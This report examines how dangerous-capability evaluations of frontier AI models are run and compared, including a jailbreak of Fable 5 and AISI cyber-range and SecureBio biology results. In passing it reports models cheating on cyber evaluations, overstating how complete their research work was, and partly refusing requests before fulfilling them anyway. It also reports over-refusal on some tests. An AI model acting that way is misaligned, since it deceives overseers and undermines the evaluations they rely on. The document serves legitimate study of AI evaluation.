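Stein-Perlman also argued that companies often based these decisions on scores that were too low. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.24 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although METR had already got 0.51 from that model's predecessor. On one set of Meta's cyber tests, other researchers raised a model's score from 5% to 100% through better elicitation. Even a good rule can give the wrong verdict when scores are that far off. He accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to suggest safety, although the company hadn't stated its thresholds.

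One reader replied that companies have little reason to publish evidence against themselves, though outsiders can check some findings on public models. That explains the problem but doesn't answer the criticism. A better defence is that Stein-Perlman mainly criticises the published evidence, and a verdict can be right even when that evidence is weak.

The 2026 cards address part of his criticism. OpenAI now gives a mark for every biology test in the Astra card and explains where it came from. Anthropic does much the same and lists the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, so readers have some idea of what would need to improve. Anthropic also warns that its DNA-screening test may reject designs that would work and pass some that wouldn't. But neither company says which combination of results would change its verdict.

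### An example from automated AI research

Anthropic relies even more on judgement when it evaluates automated AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. To judge acceleration, the company looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI rather than to extra staff or computing power.

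For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged replacement mainly from its employees' experience using the model. The employees found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to check important claims. Anthropic had stopped using automated research tests because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

To measure acceleration, Anthropic used internal data, much of which it withholds, and its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Mythos 5.1 was above the index's long-term trend but roughly in line with progress since Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic concluded that the result did not suggest further acceleration. Anthropic was comparing the model with a period when progress had already sped up, so someone using the older trend could reach the opposite conclusion. The index also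 can't show whether AI caused the change. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up inside Anthropic, which is just under the twofold mark, and the gap is probably smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

Staff judgement has caused problems before. Anthropic's February 2026 case for Claude Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees could not say that they considered it almost impossible. Five initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but did not contact the people whose answers implied less risk. Afterwards,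 15 of the 16 put the chance below 50%, and one never answered the question directly.

METR also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher, but it agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a relevant field of science. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz similarly thought that Anthropic was right to release the model but that its process for reaching verdicts was breaking down.

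OpenAI relies more on tests. It gave GPT-6 Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, the equivalent of solving 32. OpenAI says this is below its indicative mark for High, but its written explanation doesn't give the mark, so readers can't tell how close Astra came. In another test, the model tries to speed up the training of a small language model and is scored on the share of training time it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI points out that success at this scale doesn't show that a model can run the training of a frontier system.

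Google DeepMind reported only one AI research test in the 2025 results that Stein-Perlman reviewed. It first reported a score of about 0.15, then about 0.72 after recalculating it to allow several attempts. With only one test, how the company counted attempts could have determined the verdict.

The three companies could therefore all report that a model is below their AI research thresholds and mean quite different things. Anthropic's claim is mostly about what has happened inside the company. Anthropic may therefore notice a danger late, because a sustained acceleration has to begin before anyone can measure it. METR recommended tracking earlier signs, such as improvements in the efficiency of AI algorithms. OpenAI can run its tests before a release, but those tests may leave out skills that matter in real research.

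### Test scores and real laboratory work

All of these rules depend on a link between test scores and real-world harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested that link in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in 2025, the participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers. Staff assessed the results without knowing which participants had used AI.

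Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks of growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The available models included o3, which scored about twice the virologists' average on the VCT. Access to a model that beat experts at answering laboratory questions therefore did not measurably increase the number of novices who completed all three tasks.

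The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and novices may not know enough to spot such mistakes. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching.

The AI group did do better on some measures. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate hindrance to substantial help.

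The trial was too small to settle the question, because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It is therefore weak evidence against a moderate benefit and somewhat better evidence against a very large one.

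Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and a more practised user might get more out of the same models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. It also can't show how much AI would help an expert, which is what thresholds like OpenAI's Critical level are about. The industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over it.

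A developer can't use this trial to clear a 2026 model, because today's models are much stronger than the ones it tested. Someone would have to repeat it with current models, and even those results could be out of date by the time the trial ended, since OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the original eight weeks.

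## What goes wrong when unlike results are compared

Developers, governments and customers act on comparisons between models, so a mistaken comparison can change which models are released and how well they are protected. It can also make the company that tests most carefully appear to be the most dangerous.

### The penalty for careful testing

Suppose two developers each have a model that can solve 60% of the tasks in a hacking test when testers make every effort to elicit its capabilities. Developer A's tests produce a score close to 60%, but developer B's produce a score of only 30%. Both developers set their threshold at 50%.

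| Invented example | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the model can solve at full effort | 60% | 60% |
| Share of that ability the tests bring out | 90% | 50% |
| Reported score | 54% | 30% |
| Crosses the 50% threshold? | Yes | No |
| Real ability at which the tests would raise the alarm | About 56% | 100% |

Only A has to add safeguards, and it may have to delay its release and explain to the public why its model is dangerous. B can release an equally capable model without those safeguards and advertise the lower score. A customer who picks the model without the warning therefore gets the riskier product. The last row shows that the problem continues as the models improve. If B's tests keep showing only half of what its model can do, they won't trigger a warning until the model can solve every task.

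A could avoid these disadvantages by testing less, for example by allowing fewer attempts, using less computing power or choosing a basic harness, all of which would also save money. It could do this without lying, and outsiders would struggle to notice because system cards seldom describe elicitation in full. A company might also do it unintentionally. Staff may check an alarming result more carefully than a reassuring one, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it followed up only the survey answers that implied more risk.

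Gaps as large as the one in the example do occur. On the RE-Bench tasks described earlier, Anthropic got less than half the score that METR had got from an older model. This is evidence of weak elicitation but not of the motive, and a company that tested less to avoid a threshold would be unlikely to say so. Developers also have reasons to test thoroughly, because they want to know what they are selling and an outside tester may embarrass them by getting a much higher score. OpenAI still rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, despite the disadvantage to the company.

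### Requirements that depend on competitors

Some safety frameworks let a developer consider competitors' models when deciding how much protection its own model needs. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, found such wording in six companies' frameworks. The table gives the wording as of October 2025, and some of these companies have since changed their frameworks.

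| Company | What it considers | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its required safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| OpenAI | Another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase; it must say so publicly and stay more protective than the other developer |
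| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar capabilities have weaker security | Google DeepMind may adjust its recommended security level |
| Meta | Whether the model "uniquely" enables a threat | A competitor's similar model could keep Meta's below the critical threshold |
| Microsoft | Help beyond that of existing tools, including open-weight models | Microsoft could give its model a lower rating |
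| Amazon | Help beyond that of public research and existing tools | Amazon's model could stay below the threshold, if "tools" includes other models |

Anthropic's clause was narrower at first. Its 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor coming close to causing a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic broadened the wording in October 2024.

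Version 3.0 of the policy, from early 2026, extended the same reasoning to pausing development. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) described the change as a retreat from committing to pause unilaterally to committing to consider a pause, depending on competitors, and thought it had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause commitments. This makes a mistaken comparison more serious, because a company that overestimates its competitors might now continue developing a model when it would otherwise have stopped.

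OpenAI and Anthropic justify their clauses by arguing that strict safeguards achieve little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. That is reasonable in principle, and safeguards are expensive. But to use such a clause properly, a company must show that the competitor's model is dangerous enough, that its safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Williams and colleagues note that the frameworks don't explain how companies would show this.

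To apply its clause to Anthropic in cybersecurity, OpenAI would have to "rigorously confirm" that Anthropic had a High or Critical model by OpenAI's definition. Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 gives no cyber level, so OpenAI would have to run its own tests. Anthropic's filters would block many of the relevant requests, so OpenAI would need a version without safeguards. Anthropic would have little reason to provide one, since doing so could help a competitor justify weaker protection.

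Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the main exception. A company can run its own tests on them under its own conditions, after removing their refusals. So a claim that attackers can already get the same help from such a model is much easier to check than the same claim about a competitor's closed model.

The competitor's safeguards are also hard to assess. Companies keep some of them secret, and two companies can achieve similar protection by different methods. A company under commercial pressure may overestimate its competitor's capabilities and underestimate its safeguards, and both errors make it easier to justify relaxing its own safeguards. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would limit the damage if there were a common measure of protection. Without one, two companies could each believe they were more protective than the other, and both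 could relax their safeguards.

Even with perfect measurements, a developer that relaxes its safeguards because a competitor's model is more dangerous could increase the total risk. An attacker may not know about the competitor's model, may find it hard to use, or may get further by combining both models. Accidents, such as harmful medical advice, are likely to increase with the number of people using poorly protected models. If two models each had an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance of at least one escape would be almost 2%.

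Small increases can also accumulate. In another invented example, if ten companies in turn each raised the total risk by 3% and considered that acceptable, the total would end up about 34% higher. Williams and colleagues compare this with other industries, where it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers. They analyse what the clauses permit but give no case of a company using one to lower its safeguards.

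### What the US restrictions rested on

In June 2026, Anthropic tried to persuade the US government that its model was no worse than its competitors'. On 9 June it had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with looser safeguards, for selected partners. Three days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

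The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak on 11 June. Jassy also stressed his concern about the cyber capabilities of all companies' frontier models. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

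The government has not published the evidence behind its decision. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the official letter didn't specify the concern and that the company had received evidence of the jailbreak only verbally.

Officials also had reasons that had little to do with the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had damaged officials' trust by giving about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. The administration and Anthropic were also in a dispute over military uses of the company's models. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack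 of seriousness" about the release.

None of these accounts describes officials comparing developers' test scores or system cards, so they don't support citing the Fable 5 order as a case of a government misreading dangerous-capability evaluations. But the argument that followed the order shows what happens when two sides have no agreed comparison.

Anthropic later tested whether other models could produce what Fable 5 had produced in the Amazon report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, also thought the government's response was out of proportion, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions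 that defenders ask.

The officials were comparing the underlying models. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set". Both sides could have been right, since Fable 5 may have given Amazon nothing that a weaker model couldn't, while still having far more dangerous capabilities behind the same safeguards. To judge how worrying the jailbreak was, officials needed to know whether it could unlock those capabilities. Anthropic says it could not, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that allows a wide range of harmful behaviour. It also acknowledges that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak is.

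The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

With GPT-5.6, by contrast, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release beforehand, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI gave access to about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved. The government had previewed the model, but the only public explanation of what worried officials about its capabilities comes from an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), who called them "Mythos-like".

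That phrase compares models from two companies, and there is little public evidence for it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with the earlier Claude Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. OpenAI ran the models in the same harness with five attempts each, so this comparison is better than most. But ExploitBench gives partial marks, and Sol did not produce a complete working exploit on its own in OpenAI's tests on Chromium and Firefox. OpenAI judged Sol to be below Critical in cybersecurity. Nobody outside the government can say whether officials relied on the ExploitBench result, their own tests or something else.

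### Effects on later releases and on buyers

An official told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. If that becomes the rule, someone will need to define "Mythos level" and measure it in other companies' models. A June executive order required the administration to set up a classified process for assessing cyber capabilities by August, but OpenAI had to limit its release before that process existed. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes that both companies asked for a consistent process.

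A government approval rule based on each developer's own results would penalize careful testing, as voluntary safeguards already do. In the invented example, developer B could release its model freely while developer A waited for permission. Companies might also change their models. Cybersecurity experts quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) warned that developers who fear punishment may remove abilities that defenders already rely on.

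Some of the burden in June fell on buyers. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 within hours, although if Anthropic's tests are right, several models they could still use were able to do what Amazon had reported. When Fable 5 returned, its new filter blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. TechSpot reported that the criteria for getting access to GPT-5.6 were unclear, so a company that wanted the model could not tell what it had to prove.

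Comparing danger verdicts can also mislead buyers. A bank or hospital mostly needs to know how a product will behave in its own systems, but most verdicts don't account for safeguards. A model judged dangerous may even have stronger safeguards than others. Buyers would do better to ask which safeguards are active in the version on sale and who has tested them.

### What a public ranking measures

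Readers who can't compare developers on their own may turn to a ranking such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute gathered public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas that matched their expertise. They used absolute standards, so in theory every company could get an A. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades to get an overall score.

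| Area | Examples of what it covers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Capability tests, elicitation, outside testing | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety benchmarks, incidents, military use | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | Thresholds, safeguards, oversight | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | Plans and research for controlling advanced AI | D+ | D+ | D |
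| Governance and accountability | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | Transparency, reporting, policy positions | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall score | Average of the six areas | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

OpenAI leads slightly on risk assessment because it had a broader set of evaluations and worked with a more varied group of outside testers, but all three companies got a C+. One reviewer rated Anthropic's tests for automated research and misalignment highly, so a reader most concerned about those dangers might reasonably prefer Anthropic's testing.

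Anthropic comes first overall because it leads in the other five areas. Its widest lead over OpenAI is in governance, where it got a B and OpenAI got a C. A company's legal structure and treatment of whistleblowers matter for safety, but they don't show whether its model can help someone build a weapon. Letter grades can also exaggerate small differences. OpenAI's score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute's report gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in the tables and C+ in the text.

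Most of the Index measures disclosure and company practice. The risk assessment grade depends on how a company tests and how much it reports, so a company with a weak model and no published tests can get an F while one with a highly dangerous model gets a C+. The current harms area comes closest to measuring the models, but its benchmarks mostly concern safe behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities. The grades also predate the release of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

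The Future of Life Institute is open about many of these limits. It relies mainly on public information, so it has difficulty telling whether a company does little or just discloses little. It can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. Some important practices, such as security for model weights, are too secret to grade, and safety culture is hard to measure. The institute also acknowledges that the experts' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them choose their own weightings makes the grading less consistent. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns.

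Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. That may justify grading some safeguards differently, but it doesn't explain why Mistral published no dangerous-capability results. Those results matter more for open-weight models because anyone can remove the safeguards.

Defenders of rough comparisons argue that even imprecise rankings push companies to disclose more. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies, which had at first shown little or no interest in taking part. Meta published a fuller safety framework and more test results, and rose from sixth to fourth in the ranking.

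Tegmark has an interest in the Index's success, and new laws in California and the EU were pushing companies to disclose more over the same period. It is also discouraging that all five companies that answered the survey ranked above the four that didn't. This is partly because survey answers count as evidence for the grades, but most of the low-ranked companies were still not cooperating. xAI failed to respond for the first time and fell from fourth to seventh.

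Still, the argument works better for the Index than for a ranking of danger verdicts. Developer A would probably do better than developer B in the Index if both described their methods honestly, because the reviewers credit thorough elicitation whatever it finds. In a ranking based on test scores, B would place higher, and A could catch up by testing less thoroughly.

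## Having one tester examine several developers' models

The most direct way to get comparable results is for one organisation to run the same tests on several companies' models. It can give every model the same tasks, harness, number of attempts and scoring rules, so readers no longer have to work out how each developer's choices affected its score. The best-known example is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had studied more than 30 advanced systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

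A single tester can't remove every difference, though. Developers still decide which version of a model the tester gets, whether its filters are on, and how long the tester can use it. The same harness may also suit one model better than another. And readers still have to decide how much danger the tester's scores represent.

### From access to publication

For a closed model, a tester can use the public product or ask the developer for a version without filters. The public product will refuse some tasks, so a fair comparison of capability requires every developer to provide the unfiltered version.

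With open-weight models, outsiders can fill some of the gaps developers leave. DeepSeek published no dangerous-capability results for DeepSeek V4, but AISI tested V4-Pro on cyber tasks alongside GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. Both performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier.

The tester then has to choose comparable versions, ideally all pre-release checkpoints or all final releases, because a developer may keep improving a model until its release. But testers often compare one company's unreleased checkpoint with other companies' public products.

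Each model should get the same tasks, tools and instructions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic this way. They used one simple harness, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and ran every task five times under each set of conditions. The scoring rules should also be the same for every model, including the rule for cheating. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

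Equal token budgets matter more as models improve. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets, so a test that stops early can miss a difference between two models. They recommend publishing scores across a wide range of budgets and comparing models at the same budget. Because developers set their own prices, the same number of tokens can cost different amounts, so a tester who wants to know what an attacker could afford may prefer to spend the same amount of money on each model.

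A low token limit can sometimes make models easier to tell apart. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates their time horizons in cybersecurity. The limit understates their ability, but AISI accepts this because success rates without it are too high for the calculation to work. With the limit, Mythos Preview always solved the six longest tasks, while GPT-5.5 always solved five of them. Without it, GPT-5.5 always solved the sixth as well, so those tasks no longer distinguished the two models.

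Each model should also get the same number of runs. AISI's chart for the network attack described below averages ten full-length runs for some models but five for others, and two older models had only shorter runs.

Finally, the tester should publish the scores together with the conditions behind them and any runs it left out.

### The 32-step network attack

AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack rather than isolated parts of one. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. The network has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm.

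*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first comparison, which tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each doubling of the computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress. The researchers saw no plateau, so even a budget of 100 million tokens may not show the most these models can do.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. AISI later tested GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview, and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

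| Model | Attempts finished | True success rates compatible with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |

The ranges in the last column come from a standard calculation, the exact binomial interval. A model with a true success rate of 7% would finish three or more of ten attempts only about one time in 40, and a model with a rate of 65% would finish three or fewer about as rarely. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with three successes.

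So the equal scores of GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos Preview don't show that they are equally capable. One could be several times as reliable as the other. The gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview is also weak evidence by itself that one is better. If both were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would split six to three, or more unevenly, about 37% of the time.

A tester would need more than 40 runs per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. That may be affordable. In a later and harder AISI test, a typical successful run by GPT-6 Astra cost $429. At that price, 42 runs would cost about $18,000, and a few weeks of a security expert's time could easily cost more.

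The average number of steps completed makes better use of ten runs than the number of finished runs, because it counts partial progress. Mythos Preview finished three runs and Opus 4.6 finished none, but the averages are clearer evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger. The steps must be completed in order, though, so a low average may reflect one missing skill that kept a model from reaching the later steps. On AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, the first Mythos Preview got stuck on ordinary IT systems, so the test showed little about its ability to attack the industrial equipment.

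The newer version of Mythos Preview finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, which no model had done before. That result and its six finishes on The Last Ones are fairly good evidence that the newer version is stronger. A table that has one row for "Mythos Preview" could show the model level with GPT-5.5 or well ahead, depending on which version the author used.

AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. None of these results shows that a model could break into a well-defended company.

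### Astra, and the missing competitors

AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a way in. The model starts without login credentials and has to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

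Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. With results this one-sided, about a dozen runs are enough to conclude that the true success rate is probably above 70% for both models. Success rate no longer distinguishes the two models on this test, but speed and cost do. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

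All three models are OpenAI's. AISI expects to test other developers' models in the future, but for now Zero Energy can't be used to rank Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 against Astra. Some private testers' work has the same limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. These results are useful evidence of OpenAI's progress, but they can't be used to rank OpenAI against its competitors.

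AISI's test also had a misconfigured router, which unintentionally let the models reach protected internal services from the start. The comparison between the three models is still fair if Sol faced the same network, but the result overstates how well any of them would do if they started outside the network. AISI plans to fix the problem and test models starting both inside and outside the network. If it then tests Opus 5.5 only on the repaired version, the result won't be directly comparable with Astra's. For a fair comparison, AISI would need to run Astra again or start Opus inside the network under otherwise matching conditions.

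Zero Energy had other limits that would affect any model. Its computers had automated protection, but it had no security team to respond to an attack and no cloud services, which most organisations use. AISI turned off one important Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation, and it also turned off the models' cyber safeguards.

### SecureBio's biology tests

SecureBio runs the same biology tests on models from several companies, often before release. In April 2026, OpenAI gave SecureBio eight days with two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and switched off the outer biological filters. SecureBio tested the newer checkpoint on four question sets and two sets of agent tasks. Three of its scientists also questioned both checkpoints for about 22 hours in total.

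GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the highest score SecureBio had recorded. It outscored every human expert who had taken the test, which only one earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had done.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology, while Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below even its alert threshold. Yet when one tester gave both models the same virology test, VCT, both beat all the experts. So the opposite verdicts may be due more to the companies' rules than to any difference in the models' knowledge of virology. VCT can't show which company was right, because it covers only one kind of knowledge that an attacker would need.

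Refusals made other comparisons harder. On a test about especially dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 answered nearly every question and scored 64.7%. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions. It scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered, but how it would have done on the rest is unknown.

On World Class Biology, a test of very rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and scored 57.2% on the rest, ahead of GPT-5.5's 53.2%. Counting refusals as wrong answers would lower GPT-5.4's score to about 48%, behind GPT-5.5. So even though SecureBio scores refusals the same way for both models, their ranking depends on which scoring rule it uses.

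In an agent task about evading the screening of DNA orders, GPT-5.5 wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts, but it usually submitted a partly correct answer anyway. In another set of tasks, it sometimes declined a request, offered a supposedly safer alternative, and then did enough work on the alternative to satisfy much of the original request. Scoring such attempts as zero or leaving them out understates the danger, so a tester has to read what the model produced after it refused.

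### Joint testing with the United States

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work for the American government, sometimes with AISI. The two countries agreed in April 2024 to test advanced models jointly. Later that year, AISI and CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

In 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. Developers' own reports seldom support a direct comparison like this, least of all between Chinese and American companies.

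An American agency may seem to have a stake in finding a Chinese model weaker, so having a British agency as co-author makes that finding more credible. But both agencies are relying on the same test, and if its tasks favour models trained in a certain way, both will get the same misleading result. Two separate tests with different tasks would be better evidence, provided each covered all the models.

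### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. These models are now well out of date.

The exercise mostly tested how the models behaved, not how capable they were of causing severe harm. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse, including requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed complex instructions well but were more vulnerable to certain jailbreaks than its own models. In tests designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time.

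GPT-4o's willingness to help design a weapon is evidence about its safeguards, but weak evidence of whether the help would have been any good. The exercise therefore doesn't prove that one company's models had less dangerous capabilities than another's.

The exercise was still worthwhile because each company found weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic also published a result that favoured its competitor, which makes that result more believable. But the companies ran different tests, so they produced two separate comparisons, each by a tester with a stake in the outcome. Anthropic acknowledged that its setup may have disadvantaged OpenAI's models, especially in tasks using external tools. A company naturally builds its testing software around its own models, and it may not notice when another model struggles with the software instead of the task.

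Outside testers can also compare safeguards. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four developers' safeguards under identical conditions and found very large differences.

### Conditions that a tester can't fully control

A tester's access often differs between models, even when the tasks are the same. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI had turned off the model's outer filters, while SecureBio's figures for some other models included refusals caused by filters. GPT-5.5 appeared less safe than GPT-5.4 on a test of whether models refuse harmful biology requests, but filters had contributed to GPT-5.4's score, so SecureBio rightly drew no firm conclusion. The problem is worse in comparisons between companies, because a tester may have special access to one company's model and only the public version of another's.

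Differences in the access companies give testers can make a ranking of danger unfair. A company that provides its model without filters will usually get a higher capability score than an equally capable competitor that doesn't. A tester can avoid penalising the more open company by publishing results for models with and without filters in separate tables.

Testing early versions is a problem because the final model may be more capable than the one in the report, as the second version of Mythos Preview was, or have better safeguards. A pre-release report is strong evidence about the released model only if someone repeats at least some of the tests on the final version.

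Using one harness doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. McFadyen and colleagues warn that comparable conditions may still fail to bring out everything a model can do. They ran Anthropic's models at a reasoning setting called "xhigh" and OpenAI's at "high", and nobody can be sure the two settings were equivalent. Their harness also summarised earlier work once it passed 130,000 tokens, a limit they based on the model that could hold the least text at once. Models that could hold more may have lost some of that advantage.

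A tester could publish a second score from a harness adapted to each model, as ARC Prize now does, but this takes extra time that testers rarely have.

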